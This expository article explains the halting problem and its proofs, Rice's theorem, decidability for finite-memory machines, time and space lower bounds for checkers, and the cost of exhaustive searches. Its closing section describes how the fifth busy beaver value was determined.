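# The Halting Problem on Finite Computers and the Limits of Exhaustive Checking

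## Halting, undecidability and the states of a computer

The halting problem is to determine, from a program's text and input, whether the program will eventually stop or run forever. No algorithm solves it for every program. That result goes back to work that the English mathematician Alan Turing published in 1936. It applies to idealised machines with unlimited memory, though people often cite it as the reason nobody can check software completely. An algorithm does exist for machines with finite memory, which include every physical computer. It runs the machine until it either stops or returns to an earlier state. For all but the smallest machines, this can take longer than any computer could run. Engineers who need to know that a particular program stops therefore usually look for a proof about that program.

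### Programs, states and steps

A program is a finite list of instructions, which a machine carries out one at a time. The machine's next action depends on its state, which is the complete contents of its memory and registers (small storage units inside the processor) at one moment, including its place in the program. A step is a change from one state to the next.

Turing (1936), in *On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem*, used both notions under other names. His machine follows a finite table of rules and works on a paper tape with an unlimited supply of squares. Its "complete configuration" consists of all the symbols on the tape, the number of the square under the reading head and the machine's current line in the table. He called the changes from one complete configuration to the next "moves". He also argued that such machines can carry out any computation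 a person could do by following rules, so showing that no machine can do a task amounts to showing that no algorithm can.

A machine halts when it reaches a state from which no instruction leads further. This convention comes from the logician Martin Davis, whose 1958 book also gave the halting problem its name (Lucas, 2021, *The origins of the halting problem*). Lucas's examples include `skip`, which does nothing and halts; `while true do print #`, which prints forever; and `print 0; while true do skip`, which prints a single zero and then runs forever with no further effect. It is easy to tell whether each of these programs halts, but far less obvious whether one algorithm could do so for all programs.

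Computer scientists call a yes-or-no question about the members of a class decidable if one algorithm always stops with the right answer for every member, and undecidable if no algorithm does. If a program halts, running it for long enough will confirm this, but a program that is still running after a year may or may not halt later.

### The diagonal proof

Suppose that someone has written an always-correct checker, a program `halts(p, x)` that takes the text of any program p and any input x and always stops with the right yes or no. A programmer could then build the checker into a new program, q. Hamkins and Nenu (2024), in *Did Turing prove the undecidability of the halting problem?*, give the construction in its usual modern form:

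```
q(p):
    if halts(p, p) = yes:  loop forever
    if halts(p, p) = no:   stop
```

A program's text is data, so a program can be run on its own text. Suppose we run q on its own text. If `halts(q, q)` returns yes, q loops forever, and if it returns no, q stops at once. The checker always returns one of these answers, and either would be wrong, so the checker cannot exist.

The argument is called "diagonal" because it can be pictured as a table. The rows are all programs, the columns are the texts of those programs in the same order, and each cell records whether the row's program halts on the column's text. The diagonal cells record whether each program halts on its own text, and q halts on a program's text exactly when that program does not. The behaviour of q therefore differs from every row in at least one place, although the table was supposed to list every program.

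Strachey (1965), in a letter to *The Computer Journal*, reduced the proof to a two-line routine that loops if the checker classifies it as terminating, and otherwise returns. (He wrote that Turing had once given him a proof in a railway carriage, but that he had forgotten the details.) Strachey concluded that the function T, which assigns "true" to each routine that terminates and "false" to each that does not, cannot exist. H. G. ApSimon objected in the same journal. According to the blogger egdaylight, ApSimon argued that T exists by definition, since every program either terminates or does not, but that no program can compute it. ApSimon was right, because the theorem rules out only a single method for determining whether any given program terminates.

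Turing's 1936 paper contains none of this, not even the word "halt". Turing wanted machines that print the digits of a number forever, and he called a machine "circle-free" if it prints infinitely many digits. His central result is that no machine can pick out the circle-free ones. Suppose one could. Then another machine could go through all descriptions of machines in turn, keep the circle-free ones, and copy down the first digit printed by the first, the second digit printed by the second, and so on. Eventually it reaches its own description, which must pass the test because the machine was built to keep producing digits. It then has to work out its own next digit by running a copy of itself up to that digit. The instruction amounts to "write down whatever you write down here", so the digit never appears.

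Turing derived from this that no machine can determine whether an arbitrary machine will ever print a given symbol. Hamkins and Nenu regard this "printing problem" as another form of the halting problem, because if every program is made to print a special mark just before it stops, asking whether it halts is the same as asking whether it ever prints the mark. They consider it fair to write that Turing "essentially proved" the theorem, but note that Stephen Kleene published the halting version, with the self-referential argument, in 1952. Lucas thinks it is a mistake to credit Turing, since a machine may print without halting or halt without printing. But he too shows that the two problems are equally hard, so the disagreement is only about credit.

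### Rice's theorem

Halting is one of many undecidable properties of programs. Rice (1953), in *Classes of Recursively Enumerable Sets and Their Decision Problems*, considered programs that list whole numbers. He showed that one cannot decide any property of the listed set from the program, apart from the trivial properties that all such sets have or that none has. The usual modern statement is that every non-trivial property of what programs compute is undecidable.

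The theorem follows from the undecidability of the halting problem. Consider the property "prints the number 7 at some point". A program that runs forever without printing anything lacks this property, and some other program G has it. Given any program R, we can write a new program that runs R, discards its output, and then runs G if R halts. The new program prints a 7 exactly if R halts, so a checker that could tell whether any program prints a 7 could also tell whether any program halts, which is impossible. The same argument works for any other property that the silent program lacks and some program has. If the silent program has the property, the argument applies to the opposite property.

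Rice's theorem covers what a program does, not how its text looks. Anyone can tell whether a program contains a division sign, or is longer than a thousand lines, by reading it. The theorem also does not cover everything about how a program runs. For example, one can find out whether a program stops within a thousand steps on a certain input by running it for a thousand steps.

Rice showed in the same paper that the result also holds for programs known to halt with a value for every input. It holds even for the primitive recursive functions, which need only loops whose number of passes is fixed before they start. Every run of such a program ends, but a question about the whole set of its outputs depends on all of its infinitely many inputs.

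### No general method, or no proof for this program

These theorems show that every checker fails on some program. They do not show that some program makes every checker fail, and no such program exists. For any one program and input, either an algorithm that always outputs "halts" or one that always outputs "runs forever" gives the right answer, although this does not tell us which. Undecidability is therefore a property of the whole class of programs, not of any single program. Rice made the point himself: "Of course there will exist special methods for particular functions."

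Suppose the program q contains, in place of the impossible checker, a real one that is never wrong but sometimes fails to answer. When this checker is run on the text of q, with that same text as input, it cannot answer yes or no, because either answer would be false. If it runs forever instead, q also runs forever, because it is waiting for the result. Anyone who knows that the checker is never wrong can therefore prove in a few lines that q does not halt, which the checker failed to find out.

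Undecidability has one real consequence for single programs, and it depends on the choice of axioms. For any list of axioms and rules from which only true statements follow, some program runs forever but cannot be proved to do so from that list. Otherwise, one could decide whether any program halts by running it while going through all the proofs in order, until either the program halted or a proof appeared that it runs forever. A stronger list may be enough to prove that this program runs forever, and every program that runs forever can be proved to do so from some such list.

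In practice, toolmakers drop one requirement of the always-correct checker, usually that it return a definite answer every time. A sound checker never approves a program that lacks the property in question, but it may return "unknown". The theorems allow such checkers, including one that returns "unknown" for every program, so a sound checker's usefulness depends on how often it returns a definite answer for the programs people actually write.

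### What finite memory changes

With unlimited memory, a program can run forever without ever being in the same state twice. Hamkins and Nenu describe one that searches for twin primes (pairs of primes that differ by 2, such as 11 and 13) among larger and larger numbers, and prints a digit for each pair. Nobody knows whether there are infinitely many such pairs. If there are not, the program will eventually print its last digit and then keep searching forever, with ever larger numbers in memory. Runs like this make the halting problem hard, because an observer can recognise when a run halts or repeats a state, but this one would do neither.

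A deterministic machine with finite memory either halts or repeats a cycle of states forever. Deterministic means that the machine's present state alone fixes the next one. A memory of n bits allows at most 2^n states. If the machine runs for 2^n steps without halting, it has gone through 2^n + 1 states, counting the starting state, so at least one state has occurred twice. After the second occurrence, the machine does exactly what it did after the first. Since it did not halt between the two occurrences, it repeats the same steps forever and never halts.

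A checker can always decide correctly whether a machine with n bits halts by running it for 2^n steps and seeing whether it has stopped. This does not contradict the diagonal proof, because the checker needs a step counter as well as a copy of the n bits, so it does not fit inside the machines it checks.

A machine with three bits is small enough to work through by hand. The bits hold a number x from 0 to 7. The machine's only rule replaces x with x + 2, subtracting 8 if the sum is 8 or more, and the machine halts when x is 5. The program has only one rule, so there is no position in it to track, and x is the whole state.

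- From 1 the machine goes to 3 and then to 5, where it halts after two steps.
- From 0 it goes to 2, 4, 6 and back to 0. It has repeated a state after four steps and will circle forever.

Of the other starting points, 3 and 7 lead to 5, and 2, 4 and 6 lie on the same circuit as 0. Checking every starting point in this way completely solves the halting problem for this machine.

Parity gives a quicker proof that the machine never halts from an even start. Adding 2 or subtracting 8 keeps an even number even, so x never reaches 5, which is odd. This proof doesn't require stepping through any states, and it also works if x has 64 bits and sums wrap round at 2^64. The machine would then take 2^63 steps, about nine billion billion, to cycle through the even numbers, so waiting for a state to repeat is impractical even though a repeat is certain. For this reason, the computer scientist Marvin Minsky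 warned in the 1960s against arguments that rest on mere finiteness.

### Inputs from outside

The argument from repeated states works only if the state alone determines what comes next. In a machine that takes in keystrokes, sensor readings or network traffic, what comes next also depends on the input. Turing called such devices "choice machines", which at certain points cannot continue until an external operator makes an arbitrary choice. He set them aside for most of his paper.

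If the three-bit machine receives an input bit at every step, and adds 2 when the bit is 0 and 1 when it is 1, a repeated state no longer proves that it will run forever, because its next state also depends on the input. Suppose it starts at 0 and receives four zeros, which bring it back to 0. If the next bit is a 1, it moves to 1, and two more zeros take it through 3 to 5, where it halts.

One repair is to count the source of the inputs as part of the state. If the inputs are a recording of fixed length, the state includes the recording and the current position in it. If they come from a second deterministic machine with m bits, the two machines can be treated as one with n + m bits. In both cases the combined system is closed, so the earlier argument applies with a larger exponent. This repair doesn't work when a person types the inputs, because we have no bit count for the person to add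 to n.

The other repair is to follow every choice. The procedure begins with the starting state, adds each state that one step can lead to under any input, and repeats until there are no new states to add. It must finish because there are at most 2^n states. The result is the set of reachable states, which are those the program can enter from its permitted starting points. Whether the machine can halt and whether it must halt are now separate questions. It can halt for some inputs if a halting state is reachable, and it must halt for all inputs if the steps between reachable states form no circuit. From 0, the machine with the extra bit can reach all eight states, including 5, so it can halt, but it need not, because it can still repeat the circuit 0, 2, 4, 6 forever.

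So whether such a machine always halts depends on which inputs we allow. If the input is all zeros except for a single 1, the machine does halt when started from 0, no matter when the 1 arrives, because the 1 makes x odd and every odd number leads to 5.

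## What has been proved about checking machines with finite memory

A checker can always determine whether a closed machine with m bits of memory halts, because the machine either halts or repeats a state within 2^m steps. Theorems dating back to 1965 give lower bounds on the time needed to check programs against a time limit, and on the memory a checker needs. The case closest to a real computer is a program confined to m bits with no time limit. Most specialists believe that checking such programs must be slow, but nobody has proved it.

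### The cost of running the machine

The simplest checker runs the machine and counts its steps. For a machine with m bits of memory, the checker needs m bits for a copy of that memory, about m more for a counter that can reach 2^m, and some room for the program's text and the checker's own bookkeeping. When m is 100, the copy and the counter take up 25 bytes. The obstacle is time, because counting to 2^100 at a billion steps a second takes about 40 trillion years.

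A checker needs more memory if the machine takes outside input, though not much more. Listing every reachable state may take room for 2^m entries, but in 1970 Walter Savitch found a method that doesn't store the list. To check whether the machine can get from state A to state B in at most 2^k steps, it tries every possible halfway state C in turn. For each one, it checks whether the machine can get from A to C, and from C to B, in at most 2^(k−1) steps each, and it keeps halving the number of steps until it reaches one. It stores only a few states at a time for each of about m levels of halving, so it needs on the order of m² bits. It works out the same answers repeatedly, so it takes even longer than making the list.

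All these methods require m to be known in advance. A run that halts uses only finite memory, so asking whether a program halts on some finite machine, however large, is the same as the original halting problem. Trakhtenbrot's theorem is the counterpart in logic.

A quicker way to detect a loop in a closed machine is to run two copies, one at twice the speed of the other. If the machine loops, the copies will eventually be in the same state at the same time, and by then the slower one will have taken no more steps than there are different states in the run. This doesn't help with a machine that counts up from 0 and halts when every bit is 1, because it passes through all 2^m states before it stops. But anyone who reads its program can see that it halts. A slow simulation therefore doesn't show that a cleverer checker would be slow too, and a proof that every always-correct checker is slow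 on some program needs a different argument.

### The diagonal argument with a time limit

That argument is the diagonal proof with a clock added. Let D be a checker that takes the text of a program and a number T, and always stops with the right yes or no to the question "does this program halt within T steps?" From D, a programmer can build a new program, d:

```
d:
    if D(text of d, T) = yes:  loop forever
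    if D(text of d, T) = no:   stop
```

A program can contain a recipe for printing its own text, as Stephen Kleene proved in general, so d is an ordinary finite program.

Suppose D returns its answer early enough for d to act on it before step T. If the answer is yes, d loops forever, so it does not halt within T steps. If the answer is no, d stops at once, so it halts within T steps. Either way D is wrong, which contradicts the assumption that D is always right. D must therefore answer too late for d to halt by step T, which makes "no" the right answer. When D returns that answer, d stops, but only after step T. So D takes about T steps to decide whether d halts within T steps.

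The word "about" covers the cost of running one program inside another. Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, a single-author preprint, gives a precise version. If D takes t steps on d, and its input is ℓ bits long, then

c · g(t + ℓ) ≥ T − c₀

Here g is the overhead of simulation, c is a constant that depends on D, and c₀ is the few steps that d needs to act on the answer. On random-access machines, which can reach any memory cell in one step, g can be linear, and t is then at least T divided by a constant. On a model where simulation squares the running time, the lower bound on t is only about the square root of T. Pérez-Acle's main example is a gatekeeper who must tell whether a program will perform a forbidden operation within T steps. He proves the same bound for the halting version above, where the question is whether a program will return an answer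 in time.

The bound is large relative to the length of d. The text of d consists of D, a few lines of wrapping and the number T, which takes only about log₂ T bits in binary. Doubling T adds one bit to this text and doubles the time that D must spend on it, so no always-correct checker runs in polynomial time, meaning within some fixed power of the length of its input.

An extra line that recognises d and immediately returns "no" would make D fast on d, though the amended checker is a different program, and the same construction yields a different d for it. Each checker is therefore slow on some program, but no program is slow for all of them to check.

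A program with a time limit of T steps can be tested by running it in a sandbox (an environment where it can do no harm), which takes about T steps. Pérez-Acle concludes that, in the worst case, no always-correct method of inspecting the program beforehand can be faster than this by more than a constant factor, so any method that is must sometimes abstain or be wrong.

### The hierarchy theorems of 1965

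Diagonalising against a clock is much older than this preprint. In *On the Computational Complexity of Algorithms*, Hartmanis and Stearns (1965) asked how quickly a Turing machine with several tapes can print the digits of an infinite binary sequence. They proved that a sufficiently larger time limit always lets machines print new sequences. Let T(n) and U(n) be two limits on the time for printing the first n digits, both simple enough for a machine to keep track of. If T(n)²/U(n) gets arbitrarily close to zero, some machine can print a sequence within the limit U that no machine can print within the limit T.

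Their proof builds a machine that works through a list of all machines that run within the limit T. It simulates each one until the simulation produces a digit in a place the new machine has not yet filled, prints the opposite digit there, and moves on to the next. The resulting sequence differs from every sequence on the list. The condition contains a square because the listed machines may have any number of tapes while the simulator has a fixed number, and simulating many tapes on a few can square the running time. Hartmanis and Stearns extended the theorem to yes-or-no questions about finite strings, including the question about d.

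Later work narrowed the gap between T and U. Maass and Slaman credit Stephen Cook and Robert Reckhow with a version for random-access machines, in which U only has to exceed T by a factor that grows without limit. Hartmanis and Stearns showed that packing several symbols into each square of tape can make a multitape machine faster by any constant factor, so no theorem could show that a checker on their model needs exactly T steps.

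Also in 1965, Stearns, Hartmanis and Philip Lewis proved the counterpart for memory. If one memory allowance grows faster than another, some problem can be solved within the larger but not the smaller. The larger allowance doesn't have to grow faster than the square of the smaller, because simulating a machine multiplies its memory by only a constant.

### The memory a checker needs

Pérez-Acle applies the same idea to a single checker. Suppose D is always right about programs that use at most m bits of memory, with no time limit, and uses s bits when it checks d. Then d needs s bits to run D, plus an overhead proportional to the length of D's text. If that total were at most m bits, d would be one of the programs D must check, and D would be wrong about it. So s must be greater than m minus the overhead. For example, if the overhead is 1,000 bits, a checker that is always right about programs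 using up to a million bits of memory needs more than 999,000 bits.

The argument holds for any running time, so a checker cannot make up for too little memory by running longer. For closed machines, the counting method shows that about 2m bits are enough, so the upper and lower bounds are close. The one way to avoid the lower bound is to make the checker's text very long. If the checker is mostly a table of answers, its text may be longer than m bits, and the bound then sets no minimum on its memory.

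Neither result makes memory a serious obstacle, because someone who wants to check a computer can use one with twice the memory. The important question is whether the checker would finish.

### Programs confined to m bits

Pérez-Acle sets the time limit T to 2^m, because a program with m bits of memory halts within 2^m steps if it halts at all. The time bound then implies that any always-correct checker takes on the order of 2^m steps on some program whose text is on the order of m bits long. He calls this result "Finite does not mean feasible" and presents it as a fact about machines with m bits of memory.

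The theorem is correct, but it does not show that checking programs confined to m bits takes 2^m steps. The text of d is short, but d has to run D, so it needs at least as much memory as D. The proof does not show that d fits into m bits, and if D is always correct, d cannot fit. Suppose it did. If D returned yes, d would loop forever and D would be wrong. If D returned no, d would stop, and with only m bits it would stop within 2^m steps, so D would be wrong again. A checker that only has to handle m-bit programs therefore never has to check d.

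What is known about the m-bit programs themselves is stated in terms of two standard classes of problems, P and PSPACE. P contains the yes-or-no problems that an algorithm can solve in time polynomial in the length of the input, and PSPACE contains those that an algorithm can solve with polynomial memory, however long it takes. Every problem in P is also in PSPACE, since an algorithm can't use more memory than it has time to access.

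In *Simulating Time With Square-Root Space*, Williams (2025) considers whether a program M halts on an input x while using at most k cells of tape. Each cell holds one symbol, so k cells amount to k bits, up to a constant factor. The question includes k as a row of k ones, so it is at least k symbols long. The counting method answers it with memory proportional to k, so the question is in PSPACE.

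The halting problem for limited memory is also one of the hardest problems in PSPACE. Any problem in PSPACE can be solved by some program M that uses polynomial memory. We can change M so that it halts if the answer is yes and loops forever if the answer is no, then calculate how many memory cells it could need on a given input x. M halts on x within that many cells exactly when the answer is yes. Every problem in PSPACE therefore translates quickly into this one, which makes it PSPACE-complete.

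A polynomial-time checker for programs with limited memory would therefore yield a polynomial-time method for every problem in PSPACE, including every puzzle whose solutions are quick to verify. This is a strong reason to doubt that such a checker exists, but not a proof. An unconditional proof that the checking takes exponential time would also prove that P and PSPACE are different. Williams writes that researchers widely believe they are different but have made little progress towards proving it over the decades.

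His own paper makes a small advance by proving that, for every ε > 0, no multitape machine can answer the question about k cells in n^(2−ε) steps, where n is the length of the question. Earlier lower bounds for problems solvable in linear memory, on general models of this kind, had only reached the order of n log n.

The proof rests on a saving of memory that most specialists had thought impossible. Williams showed that any computation that takes t steps on a multitape machine can be redone with about √(t log t) cells. His method cuts the computation into blocks of steps, and recomputes the result of a block when it is needed instead of storing it, with the help of an algorithm that James Cook and Ian Mertz had published the year before. The lower bound follows in three steps:

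- Suppose that some machine answers the question about k cells in n^(2−ε) steps. By the translation above, machines could then solve every problem that needs linear memory in about n^(2−ε) steps.
- Redone with the saving, each of these computations would need only about the square root of that many cells, which is less than linear.
- The memory theorem of 1965 rules this out, because some problems that are solvable with linear memory cannot be solved with less.

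The proved minimum time grows roughly as the square of the memory, while the counting method takes exponential time. This minimum is proved only for multitape machines, which reach distant parts of their memory by moving along a tape. Random-access machines are a better model of an actual computer, but Williams does not know how to extend the memory saving to them in general.

### Why a time limit is easier to prove hard

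No polynomial-time algorithm can decide whether a program halts within T steps when T is written in binary. The diagonal argument proves this directly, without any unproved assumption about P and PSPACE. Pérez-Acle notes that the equivalent question about a forbidden operation is complete for exponential time, which means that every problem solvable in exponential time can be translated quickly into it.

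The two limits differ in how much memory they let the program use. With a limit of 2^m steps, a program can also visit up to about 2^m cells, so d has enough room to run the checker, however much memory the checker takes. A limit of m bits removes that room but still allows runs of up to 2^m steps. Nobody knows whether this makes the question easier, because nobody has proved that PSPACE is smaller than the class of problems solvable in exponential time.

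The difficulty also depends on how T is written. If T were written as a row of T marks, running the program for up to T steps would take time polynomial in the length of the question. Binary notation makes the question hard because a few digits can specify an enormous number of steps.

Slow checking would matter less if someone could always supply a short proof of the right answer, like the parity proof for the three-bit machine, but no theorem guarantees this. Pérez-Acle points out that if all answers to the time-limited question, both yes and no, had short, quickly checked proofs, then so would all answers to every exponential-time problem. Whether they do is also an open question.

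### How common the hard programs are

These lower bounds concern the worst case. The program d is constructed from the checker's text specifically to contradict it, so a checker could be slow on d and still fast on nearly all other programs. Pérez-Acle says that his theorem implies nothing about average running time, and his simulations found few troublesome programs in random samples.

*The halting problem is decidable on a set of asymptotic probability one* (Hamkins and Miasnikov, 2013) proves the result in its title for machines with unlimited memory. Each machine follows a table of n lines. For each line and each symbol the head may read, 0 or 1, the table gives a symbol to write, a move to the left or right, and either the next line or an instruction to halt. There are (4(n+1))^(2n) such tables, or 20,736 when n is 2. The tape has a left end and is infinite to the right. If the head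 moves left from the first square, it falls off the tape and the computation stops, but this does not count as halting.

The algorithm runs the machine for at most n steps. It gives an answer if the machine halts or falls off the tape before using any line twice, and no answer otherwise. As n grows, the share of machines for which it gives an answer approaches 100%.

The proof treats the movement of the machine's head as a random walk. When n is large, a table chosen at random almost certainly sends the machine to a line it has not used before at each of its first k steps, for any fixed k. Each new line is equally likely to move the head left or right, and the head starts at the left-hand end of the tape. George Pólya proved in 1921 that such a walk eventually takes the head off that end with probability one. One can therefore choose k large enough that the head falls off within k steps with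 a probability of, say, 99.9%, and then choose n large enough that the first k lines are all new with the same probability.

The algorithm succeeds because almost every machine crashes early by falling off the tape. Very few halt before they use a line twice. The paper does not count falling off the tape as halting, so almost no machines halt under its convention, though almost all would if it counted.

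The result also depends on the tape having an end, because the proof relies on the head falling off it. For a tape that is endless in both directions, Hamkins and Miasnikov could show only that about 13.5% of large tables contain no instruction to halt, so reading the table is enough to tell that these machines never halt. They left open whether an algorithm could decide halting for even a majority of machines with a two-way tape. *Generic case completeness* (2016) still listed as an open problem whether a fast algorithm could do so for almost all of them.

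What "almost all programs" means depends on the programming language. Bienvenu, Desfontaines and Shen (2015), in *Generic algorithms for halting problem and optimal machines revisited*, observe that in some general-purpose languages most programs may halt, or run forever, for trivial reasons. They therefore study languages in which the shortest program for any output is at most a fixed number of bits longer than in any other language. In these languages, the share of programs that halt does not approach a limit as programs get longer.

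Hard cases are not always rare. According to *Asymptotic density, immunity, and randomness* (2014), Rybalov showed that no algorithm can settle a share of the halting problem's cases that approaches 100% exponentially fast. *Generic-case complexity, decision problems in group theory and random walks* gives a related result for decidable problems, a theorem by Frank Stephan that resembles the time hierarchy theorem. For any suitable time limit f(n), some problem can be solved within f(n)³ steps, but no algorithm limited to f(n) steps settles almost all of its cases.

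In a caution about their own result, Hamkins and Miasnikov note that if every text that fails to compile counted as a C++ program that does nothing, almost every C++ program would be trivial, and the share of interesting ones would shrink to zero. Useful programs are similarly rare among the random tables they study. Programmers don't fill in tables at random, and they would fix a machine that ran off the end of its tape. The algorithm also stops without an answer as soon as a machine returns to a line it has already used, which a program that adds up ten numbers in a loop does on its second pass.

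## How many states there are and how many have been searched

A checker that visits states one at a time can take 2^m steps on a machine with m bits of memory, though nobody has proved that checking must take that long. We can work out which machines such a checker could handle by counting their possible states. Each extra bit doubles the number of states, and ten extra bits multiply it by about a thousand.

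| Memory | Bits | Possible states |
|---|---|---|
| Registers of a small 8-bit processor | 40 | about 10^12 |
| 50 bytes | 400 | about 10^120 |
| 1 kilobyte | 8,192 | about 10^2,466 |
| Minsky's million two-state parts | 1,000,000 | about 10^301,030 |
| 16 gibibytes, as in many laptops | about 137 billion | about 10^(41 billion) |

The 40-bit processor is small enough to check completely. The tutorial *Halting problem* describes a hypothetical cheap 1970s processor with no memory beyond its registers, and suggests simulating it on a desktop computer, using a table with one mark per state to detect repeated states. The tutorial gives the table's size as 4 gigabytes, but 2^40 one-bit marks fill 128 gibibytes, which a large workstation can hold. At a billion steps a second, the longest possible run takes about 18 minutes.

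The million-part machine, whose million bits amount to only 125 kilobytes, comes from the 1967 textbook in which Minsky warned about mere finiteness. He wrote that even at cosmic-ray frequencies, such a computer could take so long to go through one cycle of its states that the time in which galaxies evolve would be negligible beside it.

### What more speed buys

A computer that checked 10^18 states a second would check about 2^85 states in a year. If it had started at the Big Bang, it would have checked about 2^118 by now, enough to cover every state of a memory of just under 15 bytes.

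The fastest supercomputer on the public TOP500 ranking runs at roughly this rate. TOP500 (2026) measured LineShine, a system in Shenzhen, China, at 2.198 × 10^18 arithmetic operations a second in June 2026. LineShine kept first place in November, when the 500 listed machines together reached 19.57 × 10^18, according to Tom's Hardware's *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown* (2026). If every operation checked one state, LineShine would cover every state of 86 bits in a year, and all 500 machines together would cover every state of 89.

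Checking a state takes more than one operation, though. The checker has to work out the next state and often has to look up whether it has already reached that state, which means fetching data from scattered places in memory. TOP500's *HPCG* (2026) lists LineShine at 22 × 10^15 operations a second on a benchmark that depends heavily on fetching data. That speed is a hundredth of its headline speed and would cover about 79 bits in a year.

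Companies have built much larger data centres for AI. ITPro's *The AI data center boom is sapping the strength of the Top500* (2026) cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that the biggest known ones have the computing power of 15.8 million Nvidia H100 chips. One H100 performs up to about 10^15 low-precision operations a second, so 15.8 million of them could perform about 1.6 × 10^22. This is 16,000 times faster than 10^18 a second, but each extra bit doubles the work, so it adds only 14 bits to what a year's search can cover.

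Energy is also a limit. LineShine draws 42 megawatts. At its energy per operation, going through the 2^128 states of a 16-byte memory would use about as much energy as the Sun gives off in 17 seconds. The physicist Seth Lloyd estimated in 2002 that the universe can have performed at most about 10^120 elementary operations since it began, which is fewer than the number of states of a 50-byte memory.

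Quantum computers would help less than people often suppose. Grover's algorithm, the standard method for quantum search, finds one case among N in about √N steps, which halves the exponent in the number of steps. Searching the 2^400 states of 50 bytes would take about 2^200 steps, and searching the states of a kilobyte would take about 10^1,233. No quantum algorithm can do substantially better if its only information about the cases comes from testing them.

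These figures are for trying cases one by one. A method that uses the structure of a problem may avoid most of the cases, as the parity proof does for the three-bit machine. How much work such methods can save in the worst case is an open question. The Standard's *Shock, vindication, regret* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic each announced in autumn 2026 that one of their AI models had disproved the exponential time hypothesis, a conjecture about how long certain logical puzzles take to solve. Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi, who proposed the conjecture, and Ryan Williams are helping to organise an independent review of the claims.

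If the claims are right, algorithms can solve puzzles with n yes-or-no unknowns in about 2^(δn) steps for any δ above zero. With δ = 0.001, solving a puzzle with a million unknowns would still take about 2^1,000 steps. The halting question for machines with limited memory may also be harder than these puzzles.

### Possible states and reachable states

Most systems consist of parts, and the number of possible states of the whole is the product of the numbers of states of the parts. Ten parts with ten states each have 10^10 possible combined states, and twenty such parts have 10^20. Engineers call this exponential growth "state explosion". Checking the ten parts separately means examining only 100 states, but a fault may appear only when several parts are in particular states at the same time. State explosion is a particular problem for programs that run side by side, because each program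 can be at almost any of its instructions while another is at any of its own.

A search only has to visit the reachable states, which may be far fewer than the possible states. If the ten parts always move in step, only ten of their 10^10 combinations ever occur. A program that counts from 1 to 10 in a 64-bit variable uses ten of the variable's 18 billion billion possible values. A laptop running only this program would pass through a few dozen of its 10^(41 billion) states. The size of a computer's memory is therefore a poor predictor of how hard a particular program on it is to check.

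A program can also have nearly as many reachable states as possible states. A program that stores a 50-character line of arbitrary bytes can reach 2^400 different states before it does anything else, and people often send much longer prompts to language models. There is no general shortcut for counting the states a program can reach, because deciding whether it can reach a halting state is already the halting problem.

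For a component that keeps nothing in memory between uses, such as a circuit that multiplies two numbers, the work required for an exhaustive check depends only on the number of possible inputs. Some completed searches are of this kind.

### Searches of inputs, keys and positions

Single precision, a common format for numbers with a fractional part, uses 32 bits per number, so a function of one such number has about 4.3 billion possible inputs. A computer that tests a billion a second needs just over four seconds to try them all, and programmers do check mathematical functions this way. A function of two such numbers has 2^64 possible inputs, which would take 585 years to test at the same speed.

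In 1970 the Dutch computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra used a multiplier as an example of a component that nobody could test completely. It multiplied two 27-bit numbers, so there were 2^54 pairs to try, or about 18 million billion. He estimated that trying them all would take more than 10,000 years at some tens of microseconds per multiplication.

One processor core doing a billion multiplications a second could now try all the pairs in about seven months, and a thousand cores could do it in five hours. The tester would also need a second, trusted way to multiply, to check the answers. But today's processors multiply larger, 64-bit numbers, and trying all 2^128 pairs would take about 11 trillion years even at 10^18 pairs a second.

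Code-breaking contests have led to some of the longest searches. The security company RSA offered prizes for finding the secret keys to messages encrypted with the RC5 cipher. A volunteer network, distributed.net, found a 64-bit key in 2002 after 1,757 days, having tried more than four-fifths of the 2^64 possible keys. It then started on a 72-bit key, which has 256 times as many possibilities, and after twenty years it had tried about a tenth of them.

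A search for a key can't skip cases, because trying a wrong key gives no information about the others, but a search through a game's positions can. Checkers has about 5 × 10^20 positions, and in 2007 a team led by Jonathan Schaeffer at the University of Alberta announced that perfect play by both sides leads to a draw.

The team first worked backwards from finished games to find the result of every position with ten or fewer pieces, about 4 × 10^13 of them. It then searched forwards from the opening. To show that a player can avoid losing, the search has to consider every move by the opponent, but only one good reply to each. In all, the team examined about 10^14 positions, or one in five million of those possible. The work still took 18 years, with some interruptions, and at times used 200 computers.

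### The fifth busy beaver value

A finite search can also settle questions about machines with unlimited memory, if it goes through programs instead of states. The best-known example is the busy beaver problem, which the mathematician Tibor Radó posed in 1962. Take every Turing machine whose table has n lines and that uses only the symbols 0 and 1, and start each on a tape filled with zeros that is endless in both directions. Some of the machines never halt. S(n) is the largest number of steps taken by any of those that do. (Busy beaver researchers call the lines of the table "states", and so speak of "five-state machines". They call the complete state of a machine its "configuration".)

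No algorithm can compute S(n) for every n. Anyone who knew S(n) could decide whether an n-line machine halts by running it for S(n) steps, because a machine still running after that will never halt. Mathematicians can still find individual values, and the first four are 1, 6, 21 and 107. Radó wrote in 1963 that the fourth seemed "entirely hopeless at present", and Allen Brady published a proof of it in 1983. In 1990 Brady predicted that nobody would ever prove that S(5) is 47,176,870. *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) describes how an online collaboration proved it.

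The number comes from a machine that Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock found in 1989. This is its whole program:

| Line | If the head reads 0 | If the head reads 1 |
|---|---|---|
| A | write 1, move right, go to B | write 1, move left, go to C |
| B | write 1, move right, go to C | write 1, move right, go to B |
| C | write 1, move right, go to D | write 0, move left, go to E |
| D | write 1, move left, go to A | write 1, move left, go to D |
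| E | halt | write 0, move left, go to A |

A computer can run this machine until it halts, after 47,176,870 steps, in well under a second. The hard part was showing that every other five-line machine either halts within that many steps or never halts.

Each of the ten entries in a table can hold any of 20 instructions (two symbols, two directions and five lines) or a halt, so there are 21^10 tables, or about 16.7 trillion. The collaboration avoided looking at most of them by filling in tables only as needed. The search starts by running a machine with an empty table. When the machine reaches a missing entry, the search makes a new machine for each way of filling that entry and runs those.

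One of the first machines the search makes writes 0, moves right and stays on line A. This machine keeps moving right forever and never uses another entry, so the search settles all of the roughly 794 billion tables that share this entry at once. The search also skips machines that differ from others only in the names of their lines, and some mirror images. This leaves 181,385,789 machines, about one for every 92,000 tables.

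Each of these machines then goes through a series of programs called deciders, which return "halts", "never halts" or "unknown". Every decider is sound but settles only some of the machines, and the collaboration's skill lay in finding deciders that together settled nearly all of them.

The machines that halt were easy to handle because none runs for more than 47,176,870 steps. Some of the others fall into simple loops. Many of the rest use more and more tape and never repeat a state, so the decider needs another way to prove that they run forever.

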